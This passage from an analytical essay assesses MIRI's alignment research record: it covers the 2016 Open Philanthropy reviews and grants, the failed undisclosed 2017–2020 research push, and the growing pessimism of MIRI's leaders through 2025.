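Some of the low scores may also reflect a lack of effort. MIRI said that its forecasts roughly indicated where it planned to direct its researchers' attention, and it expected little from value learning in most years. That doesn't explain the corrigibility scores in 2015 and 2016, when MIRI forecast a 3 and scored a 1 both times. Those two years are the clearest case in the forecasts of the team expecting progress and not making it, though they don't show whether a more able team would have succeeded.

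## How did outside experts judge the work?

Open Philanthropy made the most thorough outside assessment of agent foundations in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI. Its reviewers found the work competent but not very impressive, and its advisors doubted that the work would do much to make AI safer. It still gave MIRI $500,000, and by 2020 it was giving several times as much each year.

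### The 2016 review

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty and one concerned software that reasons about itself. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), and two of them reviewed each of the four results that had been written up. It also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers.

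The fifth result was logical induction, which became MIRI's best-known work. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and wanted to keep it confidential, so the outside reviewers didn't see it. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how MIRI's agenda could make advanced AI safer.

The reviewers considered the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive," with one exception. The advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

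MIRI's agent foundations team spent roughly six researcher-years over those 18 months. It published about ten papers on its agendas in much the same period, so the reviewed results may account for half of that time, or three researcher-years. If so, a MIRI researcher's yearly output was between a third and all of what the advisors expected from an unsupervised student. One of MIRI's donors thought the comparison was unfair. The donor argued that anyone who told a bright graduate student to work on AI safety and left them alone for that long should be delighted to get results like MIRI's.

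The advisors generally didn't think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic, and Open Philanthropy suggested he might better understand how the work could be useful.

### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the detail. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, did best. HOL is a logic used in proof-checking software. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that lets HOL reason about a copy of itself, which can reason about another copy, and so on to any chosen depth. Each extra level requires assuming that one more enormous infinite set exists.

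The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that any of them could probably finish it in under a year. Nobody had yet tried the method on a program that updates itself. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected future AI systems to reason mainly by rules of thumb.

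*Inductive Coherence*, a forerunner of logical induction, did less well. One outside reviewer called its authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities," but admitted reading MIRI's other papers only quickly. The reviewer also objected that the method was extremely slow and that anyone who stopped it early couldn't tell how good its answers were. Both objections also apply to logical induction, so the later result might not have changed the reviewer's mind.

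The third paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, studies how to learn which forecasters to trust when the results take longer and longer to arrive. One of the two outside reviewers found gaps in the main proof, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in a month or two. The other thought any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two."

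The first reviewer also wondered why MIRI hadn't used the standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, conceded that the proof had been "a bit lax" and said Taylor had since filled in the missing steps. But he pointed out that the paper gives an example where the standard method fails. Suppose one coin toss settles a thousand questions, and all the answers arrive together. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster who always says "yes" gets credit for a thousand right answers after one lucky guess. The standard method then gives that forecaster more weight on the next toss, which may settle ten thousand questions. The reviewer was an expert in a neighboring field and seems to have missed the point of the example.

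### What MIRI expected

Before the reviews, Soares estimated how likely the outside reviewers were to call each paper good, "meh" or bad.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Good |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Poor |

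Soares was right to expect little excitement and to predict that reviewers of the last paper would complain about its neglect of standard methods. But he gave the most successful paper only a 10 percent chance of a good review, and he had said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

MIRI had also warned Open Philanthropy that, whether or not the research had made real progress, it was unlikely to impress reviewers without much more discussion than the reviewers had time for. If that was right, the reviews are weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer would be unimpressed 85 percent of the time if MIRI had made real progress and 95 percent of the time if it hadn't. One unimpressed review should then lower a 50 percent estimate of the chance of real progress only to about 47 percent.

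The praise for the HOL paper is some evidence against MIRI's warning, because the reviewer recognized good work that Soares had expected most reviewers not to understand. But this paper was the closest to an established specialty, in which other people had built similar systems, so the praise doesn't show that outsiders could judge MIRI's less conventional ideas equally well.

Yudkowsky had a more basic objection to judging the work by its difficulty. In a note written before the reviews and included with Soares's comments, he predicted that the techniques that eventually make AI safe would have very simple cores. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He took hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. This is reasonable, since Cantor's way of comparing infinite collections also looks easy once explained. But on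 this view, a reviewer's estimate of difficulty can't count against MIRI, whether it is high or low. People would have to judge MIRI's concepts by whether they turned out to be useful, which could take many years.

The sample probably didn't show MIRI at its best. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to learn what additional researchers would contribute, and it wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had helped write. Soares had suggested a paper on reflective oracles, which he thought had at least a 40 percent chance of a good review, but Open Philanthropy didn't include it.

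Soares also regarded *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as two halves of one result, and didn't find either paper particularly compelling alone. They dealt with respecting logic and learning from patterns, the two goals that logical induction later combined. He was interested in the conflict between the simplest methods for achieving each goal. The outside reviewers mostly judged each paper separately, although one advisor thought the conflict might be more interesting than the paper under review.

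One critic rejected these excuses and found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. The critic argued that if 100 hours weren't enough to convince Dewey, MIRI had little hope of convincing the wider field. Soares accepted part of the blame. Midway through the process, he had discovered that Dewey understood several ideas very differently from how Soares thought he had explained them.

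### Why half a million dollars?

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It decided against the full $1.5 million mainly because it had doubts about the research. It gave something partly because it was unsure of its own verdict. MIRI had studied the problem for years when few others did, and Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people clearly qualified to assess the results. Traditional funders were also unlikely to support the work, even if it was better than it looked.

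Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting MIRI had little to do with the papers. MIRI had helped draw attention to the alignment problem early on, had encouraged other researchers, and had spent a lot of staff time on the review. Open Philanthropy expected to give similar amounts to academic groups that were good but not among the very best, although it didn't consider MIRI's research alone to be as valuable as theirs. It also said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

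### Dewey's odds

In 2017 Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design, which covers most of MIRI's agenda. He estimated that if this research reached a high level of maturity while people did relatively little other work on alignment, it would have only about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI.

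Dewey was about 75 percent confident that other approaches were more promising. He was especially hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. If that worked, MIRI's research would have less to contribute, so he lowered his estimate to about 10 percent.

His main reason for doubt was that he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical theory of ideal reasoning, such as AIXI, had helped anyone fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. Soares replied that AIXI had added little because it mostly combined ideas AI researchers were already using. Soares thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better guide to how useful basic theory could be.

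Dewey was also discouraged that so few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work, although several had taken an interest in corrigibility and value learning. He saw a weakness in this argument, because MIRI's decision theory also had few advocates among professional philosophers, yet he was fairly sure it was a very significant advance in philosophy. He believed this mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously had told him so. He blamed poor communication and social barriers for the lack of support among philosophers, but doubted that these could explain the reaction of AI researchers, because Open Philanthropy's advisors had talked with him at length, seemed to understand the work, and still weren't persuaded.

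Soares had already agreed with the advisors that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He thought they disagreed mostly about two other questions, and reviewers can't settle either one by checking a proof. The questions were how hard it would be to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first.

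Dewey's 10 percent is a judgment about the value of the research if it succeeds, so it supports the wrong-target explanation but is little evidence about whether MIRI's researchers were able enough. He also thought it would be wrong to give MIRI's more optimistic views only a very low chance, such as 1 percent, of being closer to the truth than his own. Because so few others were doing this work, 10 percent was enough for him to favor some funding, and he thought MIRI was about the right size.

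### Did logical induction change the funder's mind?

Open Philanthropy's general support grew quickly after 2016. The yearly figures below divide each grant by its length, and some of the grants overlapped.

| Grant | Amount | Length | Per year | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $0.5 million | Possible value despite strong reservations |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million | A very positive review of logical induction |
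| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million | A committee's combined judgments |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million | A committee's combined judgments |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the first increase largely to one reviewer, an eminent machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. With this review, it had a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable." MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes the favorable review prominently.

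However, the overall balance of the advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of the research, and it said that it wouldn't generally give so much on the strength of one review alone. It was also less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI, since it had by then made several other grants for AI safety. So logical induction did change the funder's mind, but only from thinking the research probably had little value to thinking it was a long shot worth a larger bet. (The critic who had been unmoved by MIRI's excuses had bet Carl Shulman, another researcher interested in AI risk, $1,000 at even odds on whether the next review would be more favorable, and lost.)

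It's also hard to know how much weight to give one enthusiast, because Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had consulted. If ten eminent researchers each had a 10 percent chance of loving the paper even if it had little value, the chance that at least one would love it would be about 65 percent.

The later increases are even weaker evidence. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) states that the basic pros and cons looked much the same as before and that a committee had set the amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 grant would together cover roughly 60 percent of its expected budget for two years. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. By then MIRI was spending much of its money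 on private research, which outside experts couldn't review in the same way.

### When few people are qualified to judge

The reviewers were most reliable when they checked proofs and compared MIRI's methods with existing ones. Even on these technical questions they sometimes disagreed: one specialist thought a paper's results would take a day or two to reproduce, and another thought a couple of weeks. The reviewers' judgments of the work's importance depended on what they expected advanced AI to look like. The advisors' doubts about logic-based theories now look well founded, since today's leading systems came from deep learning, but that supports their view of which research to pursue more than their estimate of MIRI's progress.

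In such a small field, the people who understand the work best are often those closest to it. Christiano's relative optimism might have come from his deeper knowledge, or from sharing more of MIRI's assumptions. A professor with no connection to MIRI was more independent but could easily miss why a problem mattered. Adding more reviewers of either kind wouldn't remove the bias they share. Better evidence would come from skeptics who spent months on the problems and then reported whether they had changed their minds. Dewey came closest to this, and he remained doubtful.

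The advisors compared MIRI's output to that of an unsupervised graduate student, but they believed that the same student would do much better with supervision. Their comparison is therefore at least as much evidence of a lack of guidance as of a lack of talent. If MIRI's output really was no better than a graduate student's, its slow progress is weaker evidence about the limits of the best living theorists, because a stronger or better-guided team might have done much more.

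## Why did the undisclosed research push of 2017 to 2020 fail?

MIRI's largest project from 2017 to 2020 was an attempt to find a new way of building AI systems that would make them easier to understand and align. MIRI hired engineers, wrote software and told the public very little about it. In December 2020 Soares announced that the project had "largely failed." He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the theory was wrong.

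### What MIRI was trying to build

Engineers train today's leading AI systems by a method called gradient descent. They start with a network containing a huge set of adjustable numbers, give it examples, and measure how wrong its answers are. For each number, a computer works out whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the errors, then moves it slightly in the direction that reduces them. After enough rounds, the network may recognize cats in photographs very well, but nobody chose the numbers, and it is hard to explain what they do.

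Nate Soares thought that a very capable system built on such principles would be too opaque to align. In his 2018 update he described three aims, without technical details. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimization (the search for solutions that score well on some goal) that would be as widely useful as gradient descent but easier to understand. It hoped to make parts of thinking transparent without returning to older AI, in which programmers wrote the rules by hand. It also planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet studied in software.

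MIRI was not trying to beat gradient descent on speed or convenience, and Soares warned that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures soon. Outsiders still wondered what an alternative to gradient descent could look like. In the discussion under *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), Charlie Steiner argued that any program able to recognize cats would be very complicated, whatever method produced it. He suggested building it from many reusable parts, each simple enough for a person to understand. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI tried anything similar.

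The researchers went beyond theory and built software to test their intuitions. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language that rejects programs that mix incompatible kinds of data, such as a name and a date. Soares promised recruits clear feedback, because they could see whether Haskell accepted their code and whether they had a proof. Such tests can show that a program or an argument is consistent, but not that it would help anyone align an AI, so the researchers still had to rely largely on their own judgment on the most important question.

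### Engineers instead of rare mathematicians

The project began partly because MIRI's senior staff had come to think that artificial general intelligence might arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives AlphaGo as one reason. In a few months, this Go program went from being unable to beat even the weakest professionals to dominating the best, and MIRI did not think this had taken a large conceptual advance.

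Agent foundations was hard to speed up. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to do so only by hiring "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician." The ideas for the new research came from Fallenstein, who had started a forerunner of it in about 2015, and from Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could now turn these ideas into progress. MIRI (2017) aimed to hire about ten new research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and expected the benefits to grow roughly in proportion to the number it hired.

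MIRI's first engineers included Jesse Liptrap, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had spent four years at Google. MIRI (2018) then announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who maintained many of Haskell's main software libraries. Soares wanted people as capable as a top Google programmer, but told applicants they didn't need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny."

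The project therefore relied on a few people for original ideas and on many others to help develop them. Its failure may be evidence that the leaders' ideas weren't good enough. It is much weaker evidence about what a larger group of exceptional theorists could do, because MIRI didn't assemble one for this work.

The hiring drive is also a partial test of the explanation that MIRI had too few researchers. MIRI nearly doubled its research staff in a little over two years, and progress was still disappointing. But new employees need time to learn, and some of them worked on other things. Kmett mainly wanted to make programming languages both reliable and efficient, and Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, had his own alignment agenda. The result counts against the idea that doubling a small team brings quick success, but it is weak evidence about what a hundred people could do in ten years.

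### Why MIRI kept the work private

In early 2017 MIRI planned to keep the exploratory work private until at least late that year, then decide what to do. By November 2018 the policy was to keep most of its research results private unless someone made a case for releasing them. AI researchers routinely post papers online before peer review, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction its reporters had seen to worries about publishing potentially dangerous work.

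Soares gave speed as one reason for not publishing. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the journals of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed the main ideas in a few equations. Most scientists could safely wait for the equations, and Soares thought his colleagues should concentrate on reaching that stage. But a year earlier MIRI had noted that the benefits of writing up results often outweigh the time it takes. Writing for strangers is also a good way to find out that an argument doesn't work.

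Soares also wanted his colleagues to think freely. He and others had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might help someone build a dangerous AI. They reported that their ideas ranged more widely when they met in closed rooms or at closed retreats, knowing that nothing would get out without a long approval process. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence is their own impressions, and retreats can help for other reasons. In 2020 MIRI attributed much of the energy of small research retreats to their novelty and fixed length.

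The fear of advancing AI capabilities was harder to settle, because nobody could know in advance where an idea would lead. Soares gave two examples. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks the lowest and highest values a number could have. If a number is between 4 and 9, its square root is between 2 and 3. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory can't recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, and publishing discoveries of that kind might shorten the time left for alignment research.

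### What secrecy cost

Soares said openly that he expected the nondisclosure policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money, and get useful criticism. Outside researchers would lose the benefit of its ideas, and keeping secrets would take effort. He still thought the policy would speed up the research overall.

MIRI limited the damage to recruiting by paying for people to attend workshops. By the end of 2019 it had made eight of its ten planned hires, and a ninth was due to start in February. It also kept raising money, and Open Philanthropy recommended a new two-year grant three months after Soares explained the policy. But MIRI came to depend more on this funder. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy provided $1.4 million of the $5.1 million it raised in 2018, about 27 percent. By December 2020 the share for that year was about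 69 percent, $4.38 million of roughly $6.4 million. Secrecy may not have caused the increase, since MIRI held no winter fundraiser in 2020.

Outside researchers had more reason to complain. TurnTrout, a LessWrong user who was planning a dissertation on related problems, understood MIRI's reasons but expected duplicating work MIRI had already done to be frustrating. Another reader, John Maxwell, thought some duplication could be useful. He pointed out that NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software independently, because they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. But this only works if someone can compare the results, which MIRI's policy made difficult.

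The loss of outside criticism may have mattered most. Kmett, who was happy at MIRI, wrote after about 16 months there that some of his own projects didn't seem to work in private because he needed "a lot more outside feedback." But he worked mainly "around the edges" of MIRI's research and sometimes helped with the private projects when they came close to his expertise. His experience doesn't show that those projects needed as much outside feedback as his own did.

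A later MIRI project shows more clearly what an outsider can contribute. In the discussion under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a former member of that project describes a conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who had helped recruit engineers for the 2017 push. Shlegeris argued that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those of other computer scientists to offer many easy discoveries. The former member says they would have left sooner if they had heard this criticism earlier, and recommends working in public and going private only once a project starts to produce impressive results. Working this way would have given MIRI's researchers early criticism, though not the freedom from worry that Soares wanted for them.

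### From optimism to failure

MIRI's public statements show how its leaders' view of the project changed.

| Date | Progress | Explanation or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Promising new lines of inquiry keep appearing | None of the leaders expects the research "to die soon" |
| May 2019 | "Steady and significant," but much slower than MIRI would like | Software development is partly to blame |
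| December 2019 | Steady, but slower than expected | Soares expects exciting results "reasonably soon" |
| December 2020 | Limited | The project has "largely failed," and Soares is unsure why |

In 2019 Soares told MIRI's supporters that he felt less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at a problem for hours, then realize they had been thinking about it the wrong way. They might discover, for example, that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparing, was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems. But he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion, and he had expected exciting results sooner.

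A year later he no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as his main work, so his weekly sense of progress was a poor guide to whether it would succeed. He may really have become less confused, since people can learn a lot from a project that fails. But the episode illustrates a weakness in deconfusion as a goal. Researchers can feel for years that their ideas are becoming clearer without finding out whether those ideas are good enough to build on.

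MIRI's explanation for the delay also changed. In May 2019 it partly blamed the ordinary difficulties of writing software, but by December Soares was emphasizing unfinished concepts. Extra programmers help little when a team's leaders are still working out what to build. But MIRI believed more staff would speed up progress, and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

The pandemic may have hastened the end of the research push. In 2020 many researchers moved into shared housing in quieter, more rural areas. MIRI reported that they got feedback faster there, did more experiments on the most important questions, and changed direction more often. The biggest change of direction was the decision to move away from this project. Perhaps MIRI's earlier way of working had kept the project going too long, although another year of disappointing results might have ended it anyway. MIRI announced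 in its newsletter that it was scaling back the work and looking for more promising approaches. Some staff left, and others stayed to try to rescue parts of the research.

### Three possible causes

Soares's three possible causes were poor implementation, flaws in the theory, and the difficulty of the domain. Each would justify a different response. If MIRI implemented a good theory badly, another team might succeed with it. If the theory was wrong, better management and programming would not have helped, and someone needed to find the mistake. If the domain was very hard, other groups with other theories would probably struggle too.

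Under MIRI's nondisclosure policy, outside experts could not check the theory for flaws its researchers might have missed, and other teams could not try to implement it, unless MIRI shared the work privately. The policy may have been sensible if the ideas were dangerous, but it also made it harder for MIRI to learn why the project had failed.

Soares does not list a lack of ability, but it could have contributed to any of his three causes. More able researchers might have written better software, noticed a flaw earlier, or made faster progress in a difficult subject. Because a lack of ability fits all three causes, the failure is only weak evidence for it unless someone can show what went wrong. The same is true of bad management at MIRI, which could explain both poor software and an unnoticed flaw.

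### Learning from an unpublished failure

In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien said that a large research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing." He dated it to 2020 and 2021, so he probably meant this project but may have meant another. One general lesson he drew was that MIRI's smaller and clearer projects succeed more often than its larger or vaguer ones.

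A reader in the same discussion wanted MIRI to publish at least the hours spent on its secret projects, their type, and whether they were still going. Such facts would reveal little about the ideas. Sabien replied that secrecy wasn't the main reason MIRI didn't publish full lists of its work. MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and sought donors who accepted that.

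Without papers or code, outsiders have to depend on people's memories, which differ and are not a good substitute for a written record of the research. After Jessica Taylor published a critical account of her time at MIRI, Soares wrote that she was truthfully reporting what she recalled but had misunderstood some of their conversations.

The push also differed too much from agent foundations to count as three more years of the same program. It used software as well as proofs, relied on engineers as well as mathematicians, and aimed at a practical basis for building AI. But the two programs shared leaders, an institution and a belief in deconfusion, and Soares warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. The second disappointment is therefore slight evidence for explanations that apply to both programs, such as a very hard problem,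 weaknesses in how MIRI worked, or leaders who weren't able enough. It also makes it slightly less likely that agent foundations would have succeeded with a few more people and some software.

These changes should be small, because the project was unlikely to succeed from the start. MIRI had warned donors in 2017 that most experiments don't work. Suppose, for illustration, that a sufficiently able team had a 10 percent chance of success and a less able team had a 2 percent chance. Someone who initially thought MIRI's team was equally likely to be either kind should respond to the failure by raising the chance that it was less able from 50 percent to only about 52 percent.

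## What does MIRI's later pessimism add to the evidence?

MIRI's leaders grew more pessimistic after the failure they announced in 2020. In 2024 they put policy and communications ahead of research, and the agent foundations team left. Their statements from these years are good evidence that they expected advanced AI to arrive before anyone could align it, but much weaker evidence about whether talented people could solve alignment with more time, which most of the statements leave open.

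### "Very grim"

*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* records a September 2021 conversation between Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and several anonymous participants about what people could still do about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Asked how he felt about the safety community, Yudkowsky replied, "Very grim." He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems and choosing projects that were sure to produce a publishable paper. At the current rate of progress, he said, people would know too little about alignment when AGI arrived, and everyone would die. He didn't expect more money to help much, because it would mostly pay for more low-quality work.

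He was kinder about a few individuals. He thought all of Christiano's foundational ideas were wrong, but that with ten more people like him "something might go right." People at MIRI had come up with useful notions "here and there," such as Taylor's quantilization. (A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its options, because the single highest-scoring plan may be a dangerous one that its makers never imagined.)

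One participant thought Yudkowsky undervalued small problems, since people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive and how hard alignment was in total.

Omohundro was more hopeful because he thought people could use mathematical proof to limit what AI systems do. To keep a robot butler from leaving the house, for example, engineers could describe the house, the robot and its software in formal terms and prove that the robot stays inside. Yudkowsky asked what such a theorem could establish about a system whose key parts are huge arrays of numbers that nobody understands. Engineers can prove limits on the system's rounding errors, but those limits don't show what the system is trying to do. He asked whether Omohundro was picturing AI built 70 years later by completely different methods.

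Some of Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore came from the success of deep learning, which made it harder for anyone, however able, to apply the kind of theory MIRI had worked on. In its summary of the discussion, MIRI adds that he had no promising research ideas of his own. He thought survival would take a "miracle," meaning a good development that his picture of the world didn't predict. But one of his suggestions was to find more exceptional researchers who could generate new ideas, so he had not yet given up on what unenhanced people might do.

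### A hundred years with retries, or fifty without

Yudkowsky's 2022 list of dangers, *AGI Ruin*, describes an imaginary textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains all the simple ideas that work in practice. He thinks people with this textbook could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea is ReLU, a function used in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For decades most networks instead used sigmoids, which are fairly complicated and pass the training signal poorly through many layers. ReLU is far simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it.

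Scientists usually find ideas like this by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky thinks the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, leaving no second try. With unlimited retries, he would expect people to learn within a hundred years which ideas work. He thinks a deadline or a single try would be dangerous enough alone, and that people face both. He also imagines a world with a better chance of surviving, in which half of the people entering string theory, who are gifted physicists but not enhanced, moved to alignment instead "and made real progress there."

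A year later, Yudkowsky (2023) made a much stronger claim in a short online post, *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get*. He wrote that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough to reach alignment, and that people would need to enhance human intelligence first. His reason was that today's civilization and its "academic bureaucracy" cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work.

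This seems to contradict what he wrote about a hundred years, but the retries may explain the difference. With unlimited retries, researchers would learn from results which ideas were wrong. Otherwise they would have to rely on their own and each other's judgment, which Yudkowsky thinks is not good enough. If so, his strong claim depends on a lack of feedback as well as a lack of ability. More intelligent people might be better at spotting bogus work, but so might better institutions, and he doesn't explain in his short post why only greater intelligence would be enough.

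Cotton-Barratt's model of research shows how different the two claims are. In fall 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52. With the same illustrative limits as before, 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, and 50 already spent without success, four people working for nine more years would have about a 10 percent chance of solving the problem. Over forty years, the same four would have a 27 percent chance, and a hundred people would have an 83 percent chance.

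A short deadline is therefore enough to make a small team unlikely to succeed. To expect a large field to fail even after decades, you have to believe that the problem is far harder than the model's upper limit for difficulty, or that most of the extra work would be useless. Yudkowsky's complaint about bogus work is an argument for the second belief, but it is a judgment about how a whole field would behave, which MIRI's small program did little to test.

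In 2022, Soares described alignment differently, as a normal problem of mastering a scientific field, perhaps somewhat trickier than others. He was discouraged because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts, and he flatly denied that his pessimism came from alignment's extraordinary technical difficulty. Yet by early 2024, he and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. Soares may have changed his mind about the difficulty, or he may have thought that even a normal scientific problem was too dangerous to take on with so little time and only one try.

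### Policy before research

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a strategy of policy, communications and research, in which research would probably get the lowest priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the staff had become more pessimistic about solving alignment "in time" and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) says the new objective is to convince major powers to shut down this development worldwide.

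Two of MIRI's main reasons for moving toward policy had nothing to do with its own research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind early versions of ChatGPT, had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, which made the deadline look closer. The public and policymakers had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky had predicted that governments would not engage competently with AI at all. MIRI might have moved toward policy after this better reception even if its view of the research had stayed the same, so the move is weak evidence about how badly the research was going.

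The view that present-day people should leave alignment alone belonged to Yudkowsky and Soares more than to MIRI as a whole. Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, argued publicly that its greater strength in the medium to long term was research, and that it should do more experimental work. Bourgon noted that people at MIRI had different levels of hope about enhancing humans first.

The agent foundations team left that June. Senior leaders had considered giving it a different focus, or making it an independent group sponsored by MIRI, before deciding to part ways. A MIRI employee explained that the leaders didn't have enough combined hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although he thought it was good that the research existed.

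This surprised one reader, because a halt in AI development is useful only if someone does something with the extra time. The objection is a good one if the research was merely too slow, since a team that can't finish in nine years becomes more valuable if a treaty gives it forty. MIRI wasn't short of money either. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, and it went on supporting some other alignment research. So the leaders probably had doubts about this particular program that more time would not have removed. But they could have thought it was aimed at the wrong targets, or no longer belonged at MIRI, and still considered the researchers able enough.

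### The 2025 book and after

MIRI's *The Problem*, published in August 2025, gives its research scientists' view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause an unprecedented catastrophe. They would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. A month later, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that people aren't guaranteed to face only problems they can solve. Some may be too hard for even the best human scientists, and others may be too hard to solve in the time available. Both are possible, but this doesn't show whether alignment is such a problem.

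The table shows how the main statements differ.

| Year | Statement | Too slow for the time left? | Too hard even with decades? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* | Yes, at the current rate of progress | No, ten more people like Christiano might help |
| 2022 | *AGI Ruin* | Yes, especially with only one try | Not if people had a century and unlimited retries |
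| 2022 | Soares on the technical problem | Yes, because so few people work on the hard parts | No, it is a normal scientific problem |
| 2023 | Yudkowsky on 30 to 50 years of work | Implied | Yes, without enhancement |
| 2024 | MIRI on its new strategy | Yes | Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this, but MIRI does not |
| 2024 | MIRI at the end of the year | Yes, "far too slowly to prevent disaster" | Not claimed |
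| 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, online supplement | Possibly | Possibly |

MIRI was still looking for new ways to act on its pessimism at the start of 2026. The discussion under *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* continued into January, and the plan described there was to try things unlike anything MIRI had tried before.

### How much is the testimony worth?

MIRI's leaders had seen unpublished research that outsiders could not judge. They also had little to gain from admitting that their institute's main work had gone too slowly, so there is no good reason to doubt their sincerity. But they had already reported the failure of the private research in 2020. If their later pessimism rests partly on that failure, treating the two as separate evidence would count the failure twice. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues had also argued with each other for years, so their agreement is weaker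 evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately.

Their record is mixed. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, argued in 2011 that people should enhance human intelligence before building advanced AI. He recalls that MIRI disagreed because it was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment. He now suspects that it is too confident that alignment is very hard. Dai himself puts the chance of losing most of the future's value through an alignment failure at about 50 percent. He also pointed out, in response to Yudkowsky's remark about bogus work, that if people can't tell whether alignment research is real, policymakers can't tell whether Yudkowsky is right that the problem is so hard.

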